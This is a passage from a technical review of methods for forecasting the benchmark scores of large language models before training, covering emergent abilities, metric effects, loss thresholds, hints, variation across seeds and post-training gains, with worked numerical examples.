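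If a model's numbers are 0.8 and 0.3, and a task's numbers are 0.6 and 0.5, the predicted score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63, or 63%. A computer adjusts these numbers until the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible, then uses them to predict the missing scores. Models with similar scores end up with similar numbers, so the method resembles a nearest-neighbour forecast in which the computer learns from the scores what counts as similar.

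Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, applied this to 72 models and 29 tasks, with scores for 56% of the combinations. Plain matrix factorisation needs some of a model's scores to predict the rest, so it can't forecast a planned model. The researchers therefore built another version that uses design factors alone. In it, a small neural network predicts a score from up to 12 facts about the model and four about the task. The model facts include its family, parameter count, training tokens and batch size. The task facts include which ability it tests and how many examples the prompt contains.

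When the researchers hid a random 5% of the known scores, the mean absolute errors were as follows:

| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 9.5 |
| Neural network that learns numbers for each model and task | 8.9 |
| The same network with design factors added | 7.9 |
| Neural network with design factors alone | 8.6 |

The network that used only design factors did surprisingly well, even beating the network that learns separate numbers for each model. But the hidden scores belonged to models whose other scores were still in the table. The network had been trained on the same combination of size, family and batch size with results on other tasks, so it could partly identify the model.

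Some of the forecasting error comes from the scores themselves. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues collected many scores from papers and company reports, and found that scores for the same model on the same task often differ, typically by up to 10 points. This inconsistency limits how accurate any forecasting method can be.

### Large models with no test results

In the most relevant test, the researchers hid all the scores of one large model at a time and predicted them with the network that combines learned numbers with design factors. They did this for twelve models, each the largest of its family in their table. The average error was 15.9 points, about twice the error when they hid scores at random. It ranged from 8.0 points for Qwen-14B to 30.8 for Gopher-280B.

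The scaling fit used for comparison was an S-shaped curve predicting score from parameter count, fitted to the smaller models in the same family. It had a lower mean squared error than the collaborative forecasts, but its forecasts clustered near 50% regardless of the task. The collaborative forecasts followed the differences between tasks much better.

A method can have the lower squared error and still be less informative. Suppose a model scores 40%, 50% and 60% on three tasks. A method that forecasts 50% for all three has a mean squared error of about 67. A method that forecasts 55%, 65% and 75% has a mean squared error of 225, but it puts the tasks in the right order with the right gaps between them. The second method is more useful to a developer who wants to know which abilities will be strongest, while the first is better for checking whether a particular score will exceed 70%.

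The scaling fit was also rather crude. It used parameter count instead of compute, so it ignored how much data each model had seen. The researchers restricted its constants to ranges taken from another study, and they often had only a few smaller models to fit it to. A better curve might have been less prone to bunching.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that the collaborative method "surpasses traditional scaling laws" in predicting larger models. By squared error, it did so only when given the large model's scores on two tasks, which nobody has before training. Even then, they describe the two methods' errors as comparable on a separate set of reasoning and coding tasks. Adding the two scores lowered the squared error for eight of the twelve models and raised it for the other four. The error for Gemma-7B rose from 17.6 to 25.9 points.

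Predicting the missing scores in a table of models and benchmarks can work well when more of the new model's scores are known. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected results for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks and compared twelve methods, including one that averages the results of the models with the most similar scores. A form of matrix factorisation that describes each model by an overall level and two other numbers had the lowest median error, 4.6 points. In a forward test on 27 newly released models, which used only data from before each release and five of the new model's own scores, the median error was 4.8 points.

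Half of the forecasts were further off than the median, and some may have missed by a lot. But the small difference between the two results suggests that the relationships between benchmarks change slowly, even as models improve. Forecasting a planned model's scores on the first five benchmarks is the hard part, but a developer that could do this could probably use those scores to forecast many others.

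### A separate compute efficiency for each family

Ruan and colleagues tried to connect such a table of scores to training compute. They used the scores of 77 models without post-training, from 21 families, on eight common benchmarks. With principal component analysis, they found the weighted sums of benchmark scores, called components, that vary most from model to model. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly overall ability. The second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly to programming.

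Their method has two parts. Within each family, every component S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

where θ and ν are different for each family. Across all families, the same formula turns the three components into a task score:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The first equation is a trend fitted to one family, while the second pools information from all past models. A family with better training data can get more capability from the same compute, but two models with the same three components should have about the same task scores, whoever trained them. Within families, the first component closely followed its fitted straight line.

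Ruan and colleagues calculate the components from a finished model's benchmark scores, so they skip the first equation. This makes their forecasts across families much more accurate than forecasts from compute. A planned model has no benchmark scores yet, so its developer needs the first equation. A developer that has already trained smaller models in the same family can estimate θ and ν from them. For a new family, it has to use a sister model's values or guess.

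The formulas that Ruan and colleagues published show how much depends on that guess. One of them predicts a model's score on GSM8K when it writes out its reasoning:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = 2.04 × log₁₀(C / 10²¹) − 5.53

Here C is the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to be equally capable. For a Llama 2 model, C is its training compute, but for any other model a forecaster has to work it out from benchmark scores. The table compares the formula's results for three models when the forecaster assumes they are as efficient as Llama 2 and when the forecaster uses their real scores on the other benchmarks.

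| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast assuming Llama 2's efficiency | Forecast using the model's other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 61% | 60% |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10²³ | 44% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 27% | 51% |

The assumption works for Llama 2, as expected. BLOOM, an older multilingual model, was about as capable on this measure as a Llama 2 model with a tenth of its compute. Qwen1.5 7B matched a Llama 2 model with more than three times its compute. Before training, a forecaster would have had only the middle forecast, which is 35 points higher than the later forecast for BLOOM and 24 points lower for Qwen1.5. Forecasting too low, as with Qwen1.5, is the more worrying error for a safety team. It is also more likely for a new model, because developers usually get better at using compute.

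Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is mainly for studying what happens after pretraining and doesn't carry over directly to planning a pretraining run.

### Forecasting GPT-4's performance as an agent

The best-known result of Ruan and colleagues concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as operating a web shop or a database. They used post-trained models and two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. For each collection, they fitted their formula to the bottom 90% of models and used it to predict the scores of the top 10%, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

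The forecasts were accurate, although the strongest models scored more than 10 points higher than any model used in the fit. A curve based on compute couldn't have produced these forecasts, because OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't published how much compute they used. The formula for AgentBench depends mostly on HumanEval and MMLU. Ten extra points on HumanEval raise the log-odds of the agent score by 0.26, and ten on MMLU raise them by 0.23. Ten points on any other benchmark add less than 0.1.

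This is a very small test, with only a few points to predict. When Ruan and colleagues made it harder by setting aside 20% of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts followed the general trend but were somewhat too low. In both versions, the formula used GPT-4's own scores on HumanEval, MMLU and the other benchmarks, so OpenAI had to train and test GPT-4 before anyone could use the formula to predict its performance as an agent. The formula could help someone skip an expensive agent test, but a developer deciding whether to start a training run would first have to forecast all those benchmark scores.

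### How the registered forecasts fared

The same limitation applies to the formulas that Ruan and colleagues registered in advance. They tested the formulas on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. They put these models' benchmark scores into the formulas and compared the predictions with the models' scores on the target tasks.

Besides the tasks on which earlier models had shown sudden gains, the formulas covered GSM8K with and without written-out reasoning. Ruan and colleagues describe the forecasts for new models as reasonable, and more accurate than forecasts from compute. The GSM8K forecasts without written-out reasoning were "a bit off" but still followed the trend. The relationship the researchers registered between benchmarks held for models that didn't exist at the time, but they hadn't forecast how good those models would be.

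They also tried three harder benchmarks that had since become popular: GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. The new method again gave more accurate forecasts than compute did. These results are weaker evidence than the registered forecasts, because the researchers fitted the formulas after the new models had come out and left out benchmarks on which existing models did no better than chance.

Forecasts based on only 12 of the 47 weaker models were nearly the same as those based on all 47, provided that the 12 were chosen to cover a wide range of abilities. Randomly chosen models gave much worse forecasts, even when there were 16 of them. Nearest-neighbour forecasting needs past models that are similar to the planned one, while fitting a curve needs models that differ from each other. A forecaster who wants to use both methods should therefore keep the dissimilar models after finding the closest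 matches.

### Borrowing curves from other families

In 2024, Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas collected results from 485 published models and used them to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws for loss. They found that model families differ in how their loss falls with scale, but are often similar enough that a forecaster can use constants fitted to one family for another. A developer who has trained just one model of a new design can use it to set the height of the curve and take the slope from other families.

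A developer can also borrow a slope to forecast task scores. Suppose its only model scored 40% at 10²⁴ FLOP, and it wants to forecast the score of a model trained with ten times the compute. The curve fitted to the invented catalogue rises by 0.704 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. The log-odds of 40% are −0.405, so the forecast is −0.405 + 0.704 = 0.299, or about 57%. If the new family improved with compute at twice the borrowed rate, the real score would be 73%. The borrowed slope is a better guess than no slope, but the developer can't check whether it is right with only one trained model.

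Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on whole training curves from past runs to learn how scores tend to develop during training. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. Each method had an advantage, because the logistic curves received the new model's true loss, while the network received the model's early scores, which the curves didn't use.

Most of the improvement came from those early scores. A version of the network given only the scores, with no information about loss, achieved about 90% of it. Training on past language models also seems to have been important. Another neural network, trained on artificial curves instead of real training runs, was given the same early scores but did only about as well as the logistic curves. The network of Hu and colleagues also had lower error on 13 tasks kept out of its training than logistic curves fitted to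 those tasks.

This network predicts a range as well as a single score, while most of the other methods in these comparisons give only a single number. Its 80% ranges contained the real score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. When Hu and colleagues used the network and the logistic curves to predict which of two runs would end with the higher score, the network was right 76.6% of the time and the curves 63.7%.

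These forecasts are available only after a fifth of the training run, but a safety team could use the remaining time, often several weeks, to prepare for a model that looks stronger than planned.

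## Sudden gains in ability with scale

Some abilities hardly improve over a wide range of model sizes and then appear within a narrow one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls these abilities emergent and defines them as those that smaller models lack and larger models have. As training compute increases, scores on tasks that test these abilities stay near chance and then rise steeply.

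Wei and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that improved suddenly with scale. One example is an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude in compute, then did far better at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10²³ FLOP, with 68 billion parameters.

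| Ability | Model family | Training compute at the jump (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
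| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The scale at which an ability jumps depends on how the model is trained, so a forecaster can't just read it off this table. For example, Meta's LLaMA 13B later outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data.

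The last row shows how easily experts can misread a flat trend. Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a similarly large model of a different design. Google then trained PaLM with the ordinary design, and the ability appeared between 3 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

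### How a jump defeats both methods

Every GPT-3 model smaller than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on the arithmetic test, so a developer using any average of these comparables to forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's score would also have predicted close to zero. The usual correction for boundary bias, which adds the most recent gain to the predecessor's score, wouldn't have helped, because there was no recent gain to add.

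If the comparable models are on both sides of a jump, their scores will differ widely. The average of 2% and 60% is 31%, a score that models may pass through only over a narrow range of compute. The forecaster can at least see from the wide spread that something is wrong. Comparables from another family can lead to a wrong forecast with no such sign. At 2 × 10²² FLOP, a forecast based on a LaMDA model would have been near zero for a GPT-3 model that already scored clearly above chance.

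A fitted curve has a different problem, because scores near zero contain almost no information about its slope. Suppose two models, trained with 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, each attempt 1,000 questions that they can't answer by guessing. A forecaster draws a logistic curve through the two scores and extends it to 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Correct answers, smaller model | Correct answers, larger model | Forecast at 10²⁵ FLOP |
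|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 3% |
| 1 | 5 | 39% |

Van Adrichem and colleagues got errors in both directions when they fitted ordinary curves to the Delphi models' scores on GSM8K. A curve fitted to the three smallest models predicted scores that were too high for the larger ones, while a curve fitted to all models up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low for the largest. A forecaster therefore can't correct for these errors by always adding a few points.

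### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. As a model grows, its loss falls smoothly, so its probability of getting each token right rises smoothly. But many tests give a point only when the whole answer is correct. If an answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

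exact-answer score = pⁿ

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-answer score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 8 percentage points to the exact-answer score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24. Each step reduces the average number of wrong tokens by one. The jump looks even sharper on tests with few questions. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 solves about one problem in 1,000, so it will most likely score zero on a 100-question test and appear to have no ability.

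Tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula gives curves much like the published ones. It also suggests a way to forecast scores across a jump. The loss per token is −ln p, so −ln(score) equals n times the loss. If the loss follows a power law, so does −ln(score), and Krajewski and colleagues fitted this power law to benchmark scores. The forecaster still needs small models that succeed often enough for their scores to be measurable.

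The researchers tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-answer scores jumped as model size increased, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, the researchers found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Exact-answer scores also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

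"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published results on BIG-Bench, the large collection of tasks from which many of the examples came. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. Both are very common ways to score BIG-Bench tasks, which makes the 92% figure less striking. The paper also reported a better test, which rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score. This score depends on the model's exact probabilities, and the jumps disappeared when it was used.

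The researchers also created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that real ones are impossible. Wei and colleagues had already considered a version of this explanation. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was improving while the score was still flat, but this improvement didn't indicate at what scale the score would rise. They also point out that jumps occur on classification tasks, which have no long answers in which small errors could compound.

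Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises an objection that matters more to forecasters. People may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, so finding it doesn't prove that the jump was predictable. Users also tend to care about the metric that jumps, since a program with one wrong token in ten may not run at all. A developer can accept Schaeffer and colleagues' argument and still not know how much compute a model needs to write working programs.

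### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores with their pretraining loss instead of their compute. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens.

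On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese. On these, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers repeated the analysis with two continuous metrics. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier, but not in a way that showed any knowledge of the subject. For one question, it is the sum over the options of

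(probability given to the option − truth)²

where truth is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and lower is better. On a four-option test, a model that puts all its probability on one random option gets 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% always gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. In this experiment, no model did better than 0.75 until its loss passed the threshold. The same effect may explain some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores.

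After the threshold, scores rose gradually, so the "jump" on these tests looks more like a bend in the curve. This helps a forecaster who already has a model past the threshold. The 1.5-billion-parameter model passed it with at most 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, while the 32-billion-parameter model used 4.8 × 10²³ in all, about 18 times as much. A developer could therefore train a small model for a very long time to find the threshold, then use a scaling law to predict when a larger model will reach it.

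The loss forecast has to be accurate, though. The two invented loss curves with floors of 1.7 and 1.5 fitted the same small runs, but if an ability appears at a loss of 1.9, the first curve reaches it at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second at 1.2 × 10²⁴, nearly a factor of four apart. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to one tokenizer and one mix of training data. If no model has yet passed a threshold, nobody knows where it is. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from the scores of models with higher loss can't reveal every ability of models with lower loss.

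Researchers now mostly accept that the choice of metric explains some jumps in ability but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. According to the review, it is still an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

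### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

A continuous metric can also be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a 2024 paper by Schaeffer and others, measures how closely the results of models from five families track their training compute on individual questions from twelve benchmarks. It finds that multiple-choice scores become less predictable at particular steps in their calculation.

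The first quantity is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a science test, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options reduced that share to about 40%, and scoring the result as right or wrong reduced it further.

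Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong options. As a model improves, it often gives more probability to all the listed options, because it gets better at recognising plausible answers. A wrong answer can therefore overtake the correct one even while the correct one gains probability. These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, since a wrong option affects accuracy only when its probability is high enough to rival that of the correct one.

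The Brier score has the same weakness because it also depends on the wrong options, so the 2023 advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting needs a qualification. The probability of the correct answer alone is much easier to predict. But to predict a score from it, a forecaster would need a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, and the researchers don't know whether such trends would extrapolate well.

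### Attempts to forecast jumps

Several teams have looked for signs of an ability in models that seem to lack it by measuring very small success rates, making the task easier, or using results on other tests.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Shengding Hu, Xin Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method that measures very small pass rates by letting a model keep trying a problem until it has succeeded once or twice. If the first success comes on attempt 5,000, the estimated pass rate is 1/5,000, or 0.02%, where an ordinary test would have recorded a zero. The method then fits a curve to the pass rates of models of different sizes.

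"Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation" reports forecasting a 2.4-billion-parameter model's pass rate on a coding test before training it, with a deviation of only 0.05%. This is impressive, but it covers only one small model. On some other tasks, performance grew at an accelerating rate that the standard formula couldn't fit. The method also requires tasks on which random guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple-choice tests. Because it measures pass rates by sampling answers until one passes, hard problems can require an impractical number of attempts.

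In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models on examples of the task. The jump in ability then appears in less capable models, and more examples move it further in that direction. The researchers vary the number of examples, fit a formula to how the position of the jump changes, and use it to predict where the jump will occur for models that see only a few examples in their prompt.

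"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tests whether finetuning smaller models on a task can forecast when larger models will suddenly become able to do it without finetuning. It uses four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, on which larger models had already shown the sudden gain. In some cases, but not all, the method correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That gives roughly ten months' warning at the current growth in compute for record training runs. The method requires suitable training examples for each ability a developer wants to forecast.

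Ruan and colleagues think that some jumps look sudden because researchers test too few models. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 98% as compute triples. If each model in a family has ten times the compute of the last, there may well be no model in that range, and the rise then looks like a step. With dozens of models from many families, some will fall in that range.

They tested this on four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of their 47 weaker models, which had used at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and forecast the scores of the 30 stronger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, too many of the 47 had nearly perfect scores, so they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that and removed GSM8K from the inputs.

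The curves often located the steep rise correctly, even when the models used to fit them scored only slightly above chance. Curves based on compute did much worse. The preregistered formulas also worked for later models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times the higher compute limit. This test is easier to pass on tasks where very strong models score nearly 100%, because any curve that has reached the maximum score by then will be accurate.

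The new abilities therefore appeared at a predictable level of general ability. But like the agent forecasts, the curves required each new model's scores on other benchmarks, which a developer doesn't have before training.

Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution as a hint and used the results to forecast scores without hints. Without hints, the Delphi models' GSM8K scores stayed close to zero up to about 10²² FLOP. When the models saw a solution with half its words hidden, every model with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%. The hints therefore produced a usable signal with about a thousandth of the compute.

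The method works because help and scale seem to be interchangeable at a roughly constant rate. Leaving aside the limits at the top and bottom of the curve, the formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ × log₁₀C + β₂ × H + β₃))

where C is training compute and H is the amount of help. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 4.5, then raising H by one has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1,000. The forecaster estimates both constants from small models with various amounts of help, then sets H to zero for the large model.

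In the Delphi tests, the most accurate hints came from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced each token the small model wrote. The worst forecast with this method, from models with about 0.03% of the target's compute, missed by 6.6 points. Simpler hints, which only show part of the solution, were less reliable on their own. Beyond a tenfold increase in compute, forecasts were much too low when words in the solution were hidden and much too high when the solution was cut short. Averaging the two forecasts was better than using an ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons, partly because their errors happened to be in opposite directions.

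This is currently the most promising method for using small models to forecast a jump, but it needs a benchmark with checked, readable solutions. The researchers suggest that for agents, a hint could replay the first part of a successful attempt and let the model finish, but they haven't tried this.

### Runs that differ only in random seed

All of these forecasts assume that scale and recipe determine the result of a training run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training the same model many times with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

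In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs failing almost completely and others doing well. In a similar experiment with a counting task, the shape of the scaling curve depended on the seed. As model size increased, accuracy jumped suddenly with one seed and rose in nearly a straight line with another.

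The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common result jumped at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. Some much smaller models had already learned the ability. Every run failed below a minimum size, but that minimum was well below the size where the jump appeared. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably see a sudden gain and wrongly conclude that the ability requires a model of that size.

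Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the runs still formed two clusters. The clusters therefore didn't come from the exact-match scoring.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real language models. Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored 25% or more. The copies in the first group hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. With the same mix, all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better.

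The training losses of the 80 smaller copies formed one smooth cluster with no such split, so a developer couldn't have used even a perfect forecast of the loss to tell which group a run would fall into.

A nearest-neighbour forecast based on a single comparable can mislead when only some runs at the same scale learn an ability. Suppose 60% of runs at some scale learn it and score 80%, while the rest score 5%. If a developer has one comparable at that scale and trains one new model, there is a 48% chance that only one of the two will have learned the ability. Averaging many comparables gives 50%, which no run scores. A useful forecast would give a 60% chance of scoring about 80% and a 40% chance of scoring about 5%, but a developer can't estimate those probabilities from one comparable.

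Most developers train only one model of each size, so every point on a single curve has the same problem. Three small models that lack an ability are also less reassuring than they seem. If each had a 20% chance of learning it, all three would fail to learn it about half the time.

These experiments used small models, and the language models were only partly retrained, so nobody knows how often the largest training runs split like this. Seeds did matter in ordinary pretraining. The Delphi forecasts had three times the average error when they used only the original seed at each compute level. Developers can afford to run several seeds for small models, but only one for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

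### Trends that reverse

Larger models do worse on some tasks. In 2022, Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, and eleven entries won prizes. In one, hindsight neglect, a model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the odds, but the outcome suggests the opposite answer, as when someone takes a very good bet and loses. Larger models were more likely to judge the decision by its outcome.

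OpenAI's report on GPT-4 shows that the company's earlier models got worse at the hindsight neglect task as they grew, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right. OpenAI cited this as an example of a capability that was still hard to predict. Jason Wei and colleagues tested all eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize on PaLM models trained with up to five times as much compute as the models in the contest. Scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, a pattern called U-shaped scaling, and kept falling on four over the range tested.

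A reversal is the one case where a fitted trend may do worse than a comparable past model. Suppose three models of increasing size scored 48%, 40% and 32%, and the next one scores 95%. The nearest comparable model gives a forecast of 32%, and a straight line through all three gives 24%. Both are far too low, and the trend is further off because it extends the decline.

Differences between random seeds may cause some declines in ability with scale. In the counting experiment of Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy fell over part of the range as models got wider. The average for successful runs did not fall, so the decline came from a lower chance of success. Seed variation can't explain every case, but it is a reason to check several seeds before concluding that an ability gets worse with size. Lourie, Hu and Cho found irregular patterns on most of their tasks, including falling and U-shaped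 trends, and note that better metrics can remove only some of this irregularity.

### What each method caught and missed

The tests used different models and tasks, so the distances below aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Longest reported reach | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of comparables | None across a first jump | Abilities that similar models already had | Any ability that no comparable had |
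| Ordinary curve fitted to scores | No reliable reach from scores near zero | Steady gains once scores had left chance | The size of the jump, with errors in both directions |
| Smoother metric | No forecast of a later model | Gradual progress in GPT-3's arithmetic | The bend on MMLU and C-Eval |
| Loss threshold | About 18 times the compute, comparing finished models | The same bend in models of three sizes | Thresholds that no model had passed |
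| Very fine pass rates | One model with 2.4 billion parameters | Its pass rate on a coding test | Accelerating gains, and all multiple-choice tests |
| Fine-tuned small models | Up to 4 times the compute | Some jumps on four known benchmarks | Other cases on the same benchmarks |
| Scores on other benchmarks | About 450 times the compute | The steep rise on four BIG-Bench tasks | Anything before the new model exists |
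| Hints | 1,000 times the compute or more | Delphi's GSM8K score, to within 3 points | Tasks without worked solutions |

A developer who suspects that an ability is about to appear should test its small models with hints or repeated sampling, preferably with several seeds, before relying on a flat trend. None of these methods predicted when a falling trend would turn upwards.

Every method in the table also works only if someone has thought of the ability and written a test for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that one of the best ways to discover new capabilities is to deploy a model and watch how people use it. A developer may therefore have no forecast for an ability that nobody thought to test, and the first evidence of it may come from users.

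## Gains made after pretraining

A developer can raise a model's scores substantially without more pretraining compute by post-training it, letting it write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or giving it tools such as a place to run code. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any given programming problem in one attempt. With five independent attempts and tests that show whether each program works, it would solve about 83% of the problems (1 − 0.7⁵). A forecast based on pretraining compute would be the same for one attempt or five.

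Post-training now uses a lot of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. (A GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour.) OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Many of the forecasting tests in the previous sections used models with no post-training, so their errors don't reflect surprises from post-training.

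### The high end at a given compute

One way to include post-training is to look at finished models with similar pretraining compute and ask how high their scores go. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does this with about 5,000 existing results, mostly from a public ranking of downloadable models, and more than 2,000 models that the researchers tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they estimate a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute should fall below. The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

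boundary = y₀ + H / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀C))

C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve and H is how far the curve rises above it. The constant b can't be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary.

The researchers fit this curve near the top of the scores, rather than through the middle as ordinary least squares would, by penalising misses unequally. The penalty is 0.98 times the distance from the curve for a model above it and 0.02 times the distance for a model below it. A model ten points above therefore counts as much as 49 models ten points below, and the best fit leaves only about 2% of models above the curve.

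An estimate based on the single best score at each compute level would depend on how many people tried and on occasional freak results. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. The 83% model has "Benchmaxx" in its name, which suggests that its maker was aiming for high benchmark scores.

The table shows the estimated boundary for 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and whether it moved when the researchers fitted it to older models and checked it on newer ones.

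| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed difficult tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Moved most |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

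For this check, the researchers divided the ranked models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models scored above the boundary, mainly when the curve was fitted to models released by June 2024.

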